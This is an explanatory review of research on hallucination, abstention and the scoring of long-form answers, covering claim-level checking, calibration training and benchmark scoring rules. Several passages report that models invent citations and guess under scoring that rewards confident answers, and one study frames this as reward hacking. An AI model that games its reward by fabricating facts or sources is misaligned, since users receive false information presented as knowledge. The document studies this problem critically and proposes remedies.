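One of their examples illustrates the danger. Alpaca 7B was asked which four areas CSAB, a body involved in accrediting computer science degrees, considers crucial to the discipline. The correct answers are algorithms and data structures, the theory of computation, the components and architecture of computers, and programming languages and methods. Alpaca 7B listed the theory of computation, computability theory, programming language theory and formal methods. Human raters gave this answer 1 and GPT-4 gave it 3. The list is tidy, on topic and mostly wrong, much like a typical bad answer to an unanswerable question. GPT-4 was better at spotting an obvious fault. When Alpaca 7B answered a question about asset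 management by repeating the question as a statement, both GPT-4 and the human raters gave the answer 1.

Readers can't reliably judge from an answer's polish whether the model had the evidence it needed. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, gave GPT-3.5 either relevant documents or documents collected for a different question. Its answers averaged 185 words with the relevant documents and 183 with the irrelevant ones. The answers written with irrelevant documents scored better on automatic measures of both fluency and fit with the question. Some of those answers may have been right, since the model could also draw on its memory, but a reader could not have told from their length and style that the documents were irrelevant.

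Having a correct answer to compare against helps graders a great deal. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between the graders explained 0.2%. Removing the marking criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. GPT-4 had only the passage to go by, and would probably have noticed Alpaca's mistakes if it had also had CSAB's list. But many open questions have no official answer, and the key for an unanswerable question would have to record that no answer exists.

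Experts often disagree about the quality of long answers when they have no answer key. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked experts to rank long reports by AI research tools. The experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie recorded by only one of them as disagreement, and a judge model agreed with them on 51.6%. The judge's scores matched the experts' preferences better for whole systems (a rank correlation of 0.40) than for individual reports (0.25). Average scores can therefore help a buyer choose between systems even if individual scores are unreliable. But answerability is a property of a single question, so measuring it by answer quality requires reliable scores for individual answers.

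Marks from different tests are not comparable either. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former consultants rate reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria. Three AI research agents, all far more capable than Alpaca, averaged 1.55 to 1.89, below the 2.09 that GPT-4 gave Alpaca 13B, but the tasks were much harder and the graders were human specialists. Asthana and colleagues also set a report's overall score to zero if it got 0 on any criterion, so that good formatting could not make up for invented figures. A plain average lets high marks offset a zero. In Bhat and colleagues' study, an answer with 3 for both coherence and relevance and 0 for both factual consistency and accuracy would average 1.5, higher than Llama 13B's average in any condition.

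### Splitting the question into parts

The best later version of the idea grades the evidence as well as the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from text found by search. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) splits an open-ended request into sub-questions and rates how well the retrieved text answers each one.

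They started with human-written summaries of groups of news articles. From each summary, a Llama model wrote a request for a report and 10 or 15 sub-questions. It then rated every relevant passage against every sub-question, from 0 (no relevant information) to 5 (complete and accurate). A sub-question counts as covered if at least one retrieved passage scores 3 or more, and coverage is the share of sub-questions that are covered:

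coverage = (number of sub-questions whose best rating is at least 3) ÷ (total number of sub-questions)

Suppose a resident asks for a report on the town's plan to replace its bridge, and a search finds a few council documents. The ratings might look like this:

| Best rating | Sub-questions | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Why replace the bridge? What will it cost? Who will pay? | Yes |
| 4 | When will work begin? What will the new bridge look like? | Yes |
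| 3 | How long will the crossing be closed? Where will buses go? | Yes, with gaps |
| 2 | Will nearby shops get compensation? | No |
| 1 | How many people use the bridge? | No |
| 0 | Will drivers pay a toll? | No |

Seven of the ten sub-questions are covered, so coverage is 70%. If the threshold were 4, coverage would be 50%. Neither "answerable" nor "unanswerable" describes this request well. Based on the ratings, a good partial answer should answer five sub-questions in full, answer two with a caution, and state that the documents don't settle the other three.

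Rating the text separately also helps to distinguish missing evidence from poor use of it. Ju and colleagues gave a small Llama model passages that together covered every sub-question, but its reports covered only 64.6% of the sub-questions in one collection and 61.8% in the other. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) found a similar gap in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*. Their own method chose documents containing 79.9% of the needed facts. Choosing documents that contained 88.8% did not produce fuller answers, and in both cases only about 30% of the available facts appeared in the answer. With the documents unchanged, the share of essential facts the model fully conveyed rose from 34% to 42% after two rounds of reviewing its draft, naming the documents it had underused and trying again. An incomplete answer is therefore weak evidence that a question is unanswerable, which counts against the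 simple form of this view.

### What coverage misses

Measured coverage depends on the accuracy of the ratings. When Ju and colleagues compared 226 human ratings of passages with the model's, the model identified only about 40% of the cases that people considered answered. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge using ten-item checklists gave scores that were too high by 0.46 items on average. A reported coverage of seven out of ten could therefore be too low or too high.

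Ju and colleagues also removed any sub-question that none of the relevant passages answered, mainly to discard questions the model had made up. If no document mentioned compensation, traffic or a toll, they would drop those three sub-questions, and coverage of the bridge request would rise from 70% to 100% even though the resident would still want to know about the toll.

The filter can remove good questions too. One request concerns a high school graduation in New Hampshire where the valedictorian, Colin Yost, led the class in a surprise dance. The filter removed sub-questions about how many students took part and whether Yost had any dance training. The human-written summary covers both points: the class had more than 230 members, and Yost had never taken a dance lesson. Those details were missing from the selected passages, which a model had rewritten from the original articles.

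Ratings in the middle of the scale need particular care. A 3 means that the text is "partially relevant and complete, with noticeable gaps or inaccuracies", and models tend to fill such gaps. In *CLADE* (2026), small models abstained much less often when a page gave only the answer's broader category than when it gave nothing. Between 45.5% and 59.4% of their answers were correct when the page gave only the category, compared with 83.7% to 95.0% when it named the answer. Mohammadi found that even models told to keep to the material sometimes overstated it, for instance by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". If the council documents say the bridge will be closed for "several months", a model might tell the resident that it will be closed for three months.

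Coverage does not measure truth either. Ju and colleagues apply the same formula to finished reports, and they told their human raters they need not check facts against outside sources. A model that invented a toll for the bridge could therefore score eight out of ten, while one that admitted the gap would score seven.

Tying each criterion to specific evidence reduces this problem. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) planted three to five false facts in copies of 750 reports. The judge failed to score the true report higher than its altered copy in 13.2% of pairs when the checklist was written from the question alone, and in 6.1% when it was based on evidence. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) goes further and pairs each of five sub-questions with a known correct answer, which works only when such answers exist.

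An answer can get a perfect coverage score even if the question has a false premise. *Search for Coverage* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a real search query, "Why are gas prices spiking?", which GPT-4 had split into sub-questions about the main factors that determine gas prices, the influence of supply and demand, and the effect of taxes and regulations. Suppose someone asks this after prices have been falling for a month. The retrieved text could fully answer all three sub-questions, and the model could use it to explain a spike that never happened. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that models trained to write out their reasoning before answering still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions. A sub-question about whether prices were rising would expose the mistake, but whoever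 writes the sub-questions must first think to doubt the premise.

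## The view that a long answer must be judged claim by claim

A paragraph can be right except for one date, and a single label or rating for the whole paragraph doesn't show which sentence to distrust. Many researchers therefore judge each claim separately, where a claim is the smallest part of an answer that someone could check as true or false by itself. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains at least three claims, about her nationality, her profession and her date of birth. In a model's answer, the first two may be well grounded while the third is a guess.

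### Why one verdict is too coarse

Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right. On average 19 of them will be true, but the chance that all 20 are is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A model that may answer only when it is at least 75% confident that the whole answer is right could not give this one. Each claim would have to be about 98.6% likely to be right for the answer to meet that threshold.

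Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, counted an average of 50 claims in biographies written by five models, and 61 in answers to other factual questions. If each of 50 claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 8%. Judging the answer as a whole therefore discourages a model from adding details that are very probably true.

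The claims in real answers are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once. Clustered errors make a flawless answer more likely. If all 20 claims were right or wrong together, the chance of a flawless answer would be 95% and the rule would allow the answer, although the expected number of true claims would still be 19.

Refusing outright can also waste evidence the model has. Khoeurn and colleagues tested a plain search-and-answer system and found that in about half the cases where it wrongly refused a question, its search had found supporting text. They blame the system's strict instruction to refuse.

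Judging each claim separately also makes mixed replies easier to grade. In the best reply to the dog's owner, the dosing rule and the worked example are true claims, and the question about the dog's weight is not a claim. The reply "50 mg" is a single unsupported claim. A grader can mark both replies without deciding whether either counts as an abstention.

### How claims are split, checked and scored

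*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. The model writes its answer.
2. A second model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. A verifier, which may be another model or a web search, checks each claim.
4. A program turns each result into a confidence score from 0 to 1.
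5. The program adjusts the scores to match how often such claims turn out to be right, and combines them if the user needs one figure for the whole answer.

The last step, combining the claim scores into one, can bring back the original problem. If 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.3, their average is 0.92, which hides the doubtful claim, while their minimum is 0.3, which makes the other 19 look doubtful too.

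Many studies check claims with a tool called VeriScore, which compares each one with web search results. It calculates two figures, often called factuality and helpfulness:

factuality = supported claims ÷ all claims

helpfulness = supported claims ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

*K* is the number of supported claims expected for that type of question, usually the median across models. The overall score is the F1 of the two figures.

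These checks are useful but noisy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, and the two runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It treats a true claim as false when the search results contain no evidence for it, so its factuality scores are probably too low. Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of the web lowered factuality scores by about 20 points.

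A model also needs a measure of its confidence in each claim to decide which ones to include. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, use the probabilities it gave to its words, or have it answer several times and see which claims recur. The percentages should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence are true. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% for every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help it choose which claims to drop.

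AUROC is a better guide. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For biographies by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, Goren and colleagues got 0.74 by asking for confidence as a percentage and 0.69 from the best measure based on word probabilities.

Scoring smaller units of an answer does not always work better. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared repeated answers to the same prompt and found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. But in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the AUROC for individual claims was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, and confidence predicted the correctness of whole lines much better.

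### Replacing a doubtful detail with a vaguer one

The simplest use of claim-level confidence is to delete doubtful claims. Goren and colleagues instead replace them with vaguer ones, a method they call selective abstraction. In 2023 Google's Bard chatbot said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system, but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. Without the words "very first", the statement would have been true and still informative.

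The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each a confidence score. For each claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes less and less specific versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe". It scores these too and keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. It then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

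Goren and colleagues measure how much information survives by estimating how far each claim narrows the possibilities. If *N* is the number of things of the same type and *n* is the number that fit the claim, the information is 1 − (log *n* ÷ log *N*). Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

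In one example, gpt-oss-120b described the 1967 outbreak of Marburg virus, and the checker found no support for 26% of its claims. With a threshold of 90%, the unsupported share fell to 14% and the answer kept 83% of its information. With a threshold of 98%, the share fell to 6%, but the answer kept only 47% of its information. It now said the monkeys were imported from Africa, where the original answer had said "imported from Uganda".

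Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 other questions. Their combined measure of error rates at different levels of retained information was 21% lower than with deletion on the biographies and 13% lower on the other questions. Much of the benefit seems to come from working claim by claim. When they asked the models to revise a whole answer at once, the share of unsupported claims in the biographies was 11 percentage points higher for the same amount of information. Asking for revisions one claim at a time did nearly as well as the full method.

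The method fails when the model gives high confidence to a false claim. Even at a 99% threshold, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generated a biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey that included the claim that the Oakland Raiders picked him 14th in the 2009 draft, when they actually picked him seventh. High thresholds also produce uninformative sentences, such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult" in a biography of the film director George Cukor.

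Stronger models may gain less from abstraction. Judge models rated the abstracted answer above the original in 58 of 100 pairs and below it in 21. For GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, they rated the abstracted answer higher in only three of 20 pairs and the original higher in 12. The original was often just as accurate and more detailed.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Selective abstraction edits an answer after the model has written it. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) instead train a model to consider its confidence in each claim while it is still reasoning. In one example, about the strike before Chicago's Haymarket Riot of 1886, the model gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. The final answer includes only the second claim.

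The training has three stages. In the first stage, the model learns to list its claims with a confidence score for each, from examples whose scores Liu and Wang corrected using web checks. It also earns rewards for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning. In the second, it trains on pairs of responses with essentially the same claims but different confidence scores, and learns to give scores that better match the facts. In the third, it earns 0.4 points for each true claim and loses 0.6 for each false one, so including a claim raises its expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. This reward does not apply to the confidence scores.

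Liu and Wang keep these stages separate because training for truth and calibration together made the model overconfident. As more of its claims became true, it could earn most of the reward by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. Their best jointly trained model had an AUROC of 0.621 on FactBench, a collection of prompts that tend to provoke hallucinations. Training in stages raised this to 0.667.

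They used Llama 3.1 8B and dropped claims with confidence below 0.8 from the final answers. The share of supported claims rose from 74.5% for the original model to 90.2% on one set of open-ended questions, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The results for the two models aren't fully comparable, because the trained model's claims came from its own list, while the original model's were extracted from its answers with VeriScore. An AUROC of 0.667 means that a false claim gets higher confidence than a true one about a third of the time. Training did not improve AUROC on biographies.

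### Exploring first and committing later

A reasoning model can consider a doubtful idea without putting it in the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) use this in *Only Say What You Know*, with a method they call calibration-aware generation. They collect a model's reasoning and answers, check the claims in each reasoning step, and label the step reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using facts only from the reliable steps. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers, and learns to produce both itself. Smaller models can then get further training from a larger one.

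The labels influence what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable", answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The best results came from requiring support for only about 40% to 50% of the claims in a step, so a step could be labeled "reliable" even if half or more of its claims were unsupported.

Luo and colleagues tested five models on five collections of factual requests, and compared their method with training models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong. These are average VeriScore results for three of the models, before any extra training from a larger model:

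| Model | Measure | Original | Trained to abstain | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Factuality | 60.2 | 32.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Helpfulness | 79.4 | 32.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Factuality | 62.7 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 47.3 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factuality | 62.9 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | 67.7 | 25.4 | 79.0 |

The gains from calibration-aware generation are large, but VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores. Amatya and colleagues found another reason for caution about such gains in general. They retrained one model with five earlier methods for improving factuality, and none made it substantially better than the original on a common set of tests. They did not test the methods of Liu and Wang or Luo and colleagues.

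### Does abstention really do so badly?

Luo and colleagues conclude that abstention works poorly for long answers because refusing to answer is unhelpful. That explains the fall in helpfulness, but not why factuality also roughly halved for Qwen3-8B, since a refusal contains no false claims.

The scoring rule explains much of this. A response without any supported claims scores zero on every measure, including factuality, so a biography with one true claim and 29 false ones scores higher than an honest refusal.

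Suppose one model answers ten requests with 30 claims each, of which 60% are true. Another refuses four of the requests and answers the other six with 30 claims each, of which 80% are true. The first model makes 120 false claims and the second makes 36. But each refusal counts as zero when factuality is averaged over all ten requests, so the second model scores 48% and the first scores 60%.

Something similar may have happened with Qwen3-8B. If the answers it still gave after abstention training were as full as before, its helpfulness score implies that it answered about 40% of the requests. About 80% of the claims in those answers would then be supported, up from 60% before the training. But the scores would also fit a model that answered 54% of the requests, more briefly and no more accurately, so we can't tell from them whether abstention removed the worst answers.

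Amatya and colleagues show how much the rule can matter. One of their models gave mostly one-word answers to long-form questions and scored 10% for factuality on one test. When they left out the responses that contained no claims, it scored 78%.

Abstaining is unhelpful when the question is answerable, because someone who asked for a biography gets nothing. But a model also scores zero when it is right to abstain, so these scores cannot show whether abstention is a bad policy for unanswerable questions. A fairer test would include questions known to be unanswerable, calculate factuality only from responses that make claims, and report how often the model abstained.

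### True claims that miss the point

The main objection to judging claims one by one is that a response can contain only true statements and still fail the user. If a user asks why Abraham Lincoln won the Nobel Peace Prize, a model could reply that he led the Union through the Civil War, issued the Emancipation Proclamation and worked to abolish slavery. A claim checker would give this reply full marks for factuality because every claim is true, but the reply does not mention that Lincoln died in 1865, before the first Nobel Prizes were awarded in 1901.

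VeriScore's measure of helpfulness does not solve the problem, because it counts true claims whether or not they answer the question. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long responses from most of the models they tested. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered factuality scores by 4 to 15 points. Those figures are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims that the judging model removed as irrelevant were in fact irrelevant. One training method they studied made the problem worse by rewarding true claims equally whether or not they were relevant.

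The best reply is to judge the question claim by claim too. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) has a model list everything a question states or assumes as separate claims. For example, a question about Indira Gandhi's economic policies as Chief Minister of Gujarat includes the false claim that she held that office, when she was in fact Prime Minister of India. The model then explains every false assumption to the user. A grader that also checked the answer's relevance, as in Liu and Wang's training, could catch both the evasive paragraph about Lincoln and an accurate digression.

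This reply works only if the model finds the right assumptions and checks them well. The annotators of CREPE often disagreed about what a question assumed. If a checker were as unreliable as VeriScore when rejecting claims, about a third of its objections would be wrong. The share would probably be higher in ordinary use, where most assumptions are true. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* therefore grades responses on two scales. For questions with a false premise, the lowest mark goes to answers that ignore the mistake or change the subject. For ordinary questions, it goes to answers that accuse the user of a mistake they did not make.

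## The view that training and tests reward guessing

Under the scoring rule that Luo and colleagues used, a refusal scored zero, the same as an answer in which every claim was false. A developer who chooses models by such a rule has no reason to prefer one that admits ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most influential tests of language models share this flaw, and that it helps explain why hallucinations persist. They say that learning to imitate text leads a model to produce some false statements, and that later training fails to remove them because developers judge their models on tests that reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

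In one example, Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

### Why imitating text produces errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Some of its errors must come from mistakes in those documents, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if every document were true.

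"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares producing valid text with judging whether a text is valid. Because a language model gives every text a probability, it can be used as a judge that accepts texts with a probability above a cutoff. If this judge makes many mistakes, the model must produce many invalid texts.

Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| texts in them. Half the examples in the judging test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are false texts drawn at random from *E*. The judge accepts a text if the model's probability for it is above 1 ÷ |*E*|. The result is:

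err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces a false text.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*| ÷ |*E*| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cutoff and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

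The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Each false text makes up 1 ÷ 2|*E*| of the test. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the model must be producing it with a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*|, more than twice its share of the test. Suppose the judge also wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share *q* of the training distribution, and so *q* ÷ 2 of the test. A calibrated model gives a total probability of about *q* to the texts below the cutoff. The valid ones among them can account for at most |*V*| ÷ |*E*| of that, so the rest must go to false texts.

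For questions, the second term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of false responses to any question. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of people who never appear in its training data, and the text it imitates always gives a date. The model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is correct on the false half of the test and wrong on the valid half, so err_iiv is 50%. Each question has 364 false responses and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 100% − 2/364, or 99.45%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

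### Facts that appear once

Real training data covers some people often, some once and most never. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing using Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear just once, about a fifth of the next birthdays will probably be new. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

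In part of the proof, a model memorizes every birthday it has seen, even those it saw only once, and guesses the rest. Its errors are then about people whose birthdays it never saw, and the number of birthdays that appeared once only indicates how many guesses it will make.

The exact theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts three corrections from the share of facts seen once: δ, a term for the number of wrong answers, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections for birthdays total about two percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is 90 points, which makes the theorem useless.

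The theory correctly predicts that models will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the data many times. It is less good at explaining why models invent references to books and articles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, observe that most publications are mentioned in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it attributes one of the best-known kinds of hallucination to a different cause.

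The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text very badly. Pretraining pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make the model less calibrated in order to reduce false statements.

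### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know."

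They checked ten well-known tests, or benchmarks, drawn from four public leaderboards in mid-2025:

| How the test is scored | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or a match with the correct answer | BBH, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Match with the correct answer to a maths problem | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
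| Automatic check of instructions or computer code | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| A model's rating from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

WildBench is the closest of these to long-form question answering, since it uses real conversations with chatbots. Under its grading instructions, a response that does not help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, and a fair response with some issues, such as hallucinations, scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

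The survey is small and covers only the most prominent leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues point out that some less prominent tests give credit for admitting ignorance, including a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the correct answer. Still, nine out of ten is a striking result for the tests that companies quote when they launch a model.

A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrates what accuracy hides:

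| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The same comparison suggests that leaderboards do not force developers to reward guessing, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on a test like this. A company can penalize wrong answers in its own training even if public tests do not. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in practice optimize scores throughout a model's development, including when they select data and designs. This is plausible, and people inside OpenAI are well placed to know, but the paper offers no experiment showing that changing the tests changes the models companies build.

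### Charging for wrong answers

Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score is:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. Answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above the threshold.

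With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and, more recently, AA-Omniscience, a test of models' factual knowledge. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this practice because few people pay attention to specialized hallucination tests. How confident a model should be before answering depends on the use, since a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, while a made-up expansion of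 an acronym does little harm. A model can adjust to a stated penalty, as students do in an exam.

In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Each cell gives the average score without this consistency check, then with it:

| Model | Accuracy | 1-point penalty, not stated | 1-point penalty, stated |
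|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Judged on accuracy alone, all four models did better without the check. When the scoring included a penalty, the check improved every model's score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped, most of all for Grok 4, whose score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

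But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Telling a model the penalty evidently does not replace training it to respond to that penalty. The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would lead testers to choose a different method. Kalai and colleagues did not train any model under the new rule, although other researchers have trained models with a reward for falling back on "I don't know".

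### What raters prefer

Besides benchmarks, another possible source of pressure to guess is training on human preferences, which many developers use. Raters compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If raters like confident, complete replies and rarely check them, an invented detail will score as well as a true one. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, include overconfidence from this kind of training among the causes of hallucination.

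However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can probably recognize a familiar myth far more easily than a wrong date in an obscure biography, so training may remove the errors they notice and leave or even encourage the rest.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea on open models at successive stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no correct source, so any citation for them had to be invented. Naboulsi publicly recorded the predictions before running the tests.

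The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations made the models with further training fabricate much more, but not the models that had only been pretrained, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also built a simple automatic rater that scored the surface features of citations without checking whether the sources existed. It rated the output of the models with further training higher 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations.

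These results fit the idea that careless rating encourages invention, but they do not establish it. Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it did not, even after the study grew from 12 model versions to 15. Trained models may also invent citations simply because they have learned to do what users ask. The automatic rater shows what a careless judge would prefer, but human raters may have different preferences.

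The large rise fits poorly with the first half of Kalai and colleagues' account, in which pretraining creates the problem and later training does not fully remove it. Here later training seems to have created most of it. Part of the rise may be an artifact, since a pretrained model often just continues a text and may offer few citations of any kind. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods may make some hallucinations worse.

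*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats the claim that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis and describes the experiment still needed to test it. Researchers would randomly assign different rewards to training runs, then measure hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions.

### Forms that require an entry

The way a model is used can also push it to answer. Businesses often have models fill in forms for other software to read, and a form may have no way to express uncertainty. If a clinic's software required a number under "dose in mg", the model could not give the dog's owner the best reply, which includes a rule and a question about the dog's weight.

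Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models the same material and changed only the format of the answer. The main test used 40 social media posts that came with counts of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, and asked how people were reacting. Nobody could tell from the material, so any description of the reaction was an invention. The models answered in a few sentences of prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, or in a form that required a choice of sentiment, a list of themes and a typical quotation. These are the shares of responses that invented a reaction:

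| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that a format can cause hallucination. In prose, it answered that it had no replies to go on, and it used the option not to answer whenever the form had one, but it invented a reaction every time the form required an entry. Haiku and Opus scored low on the last form mostly because they refused to fill it in, Haiku in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. These refusals were honest, but they would crash many programs.

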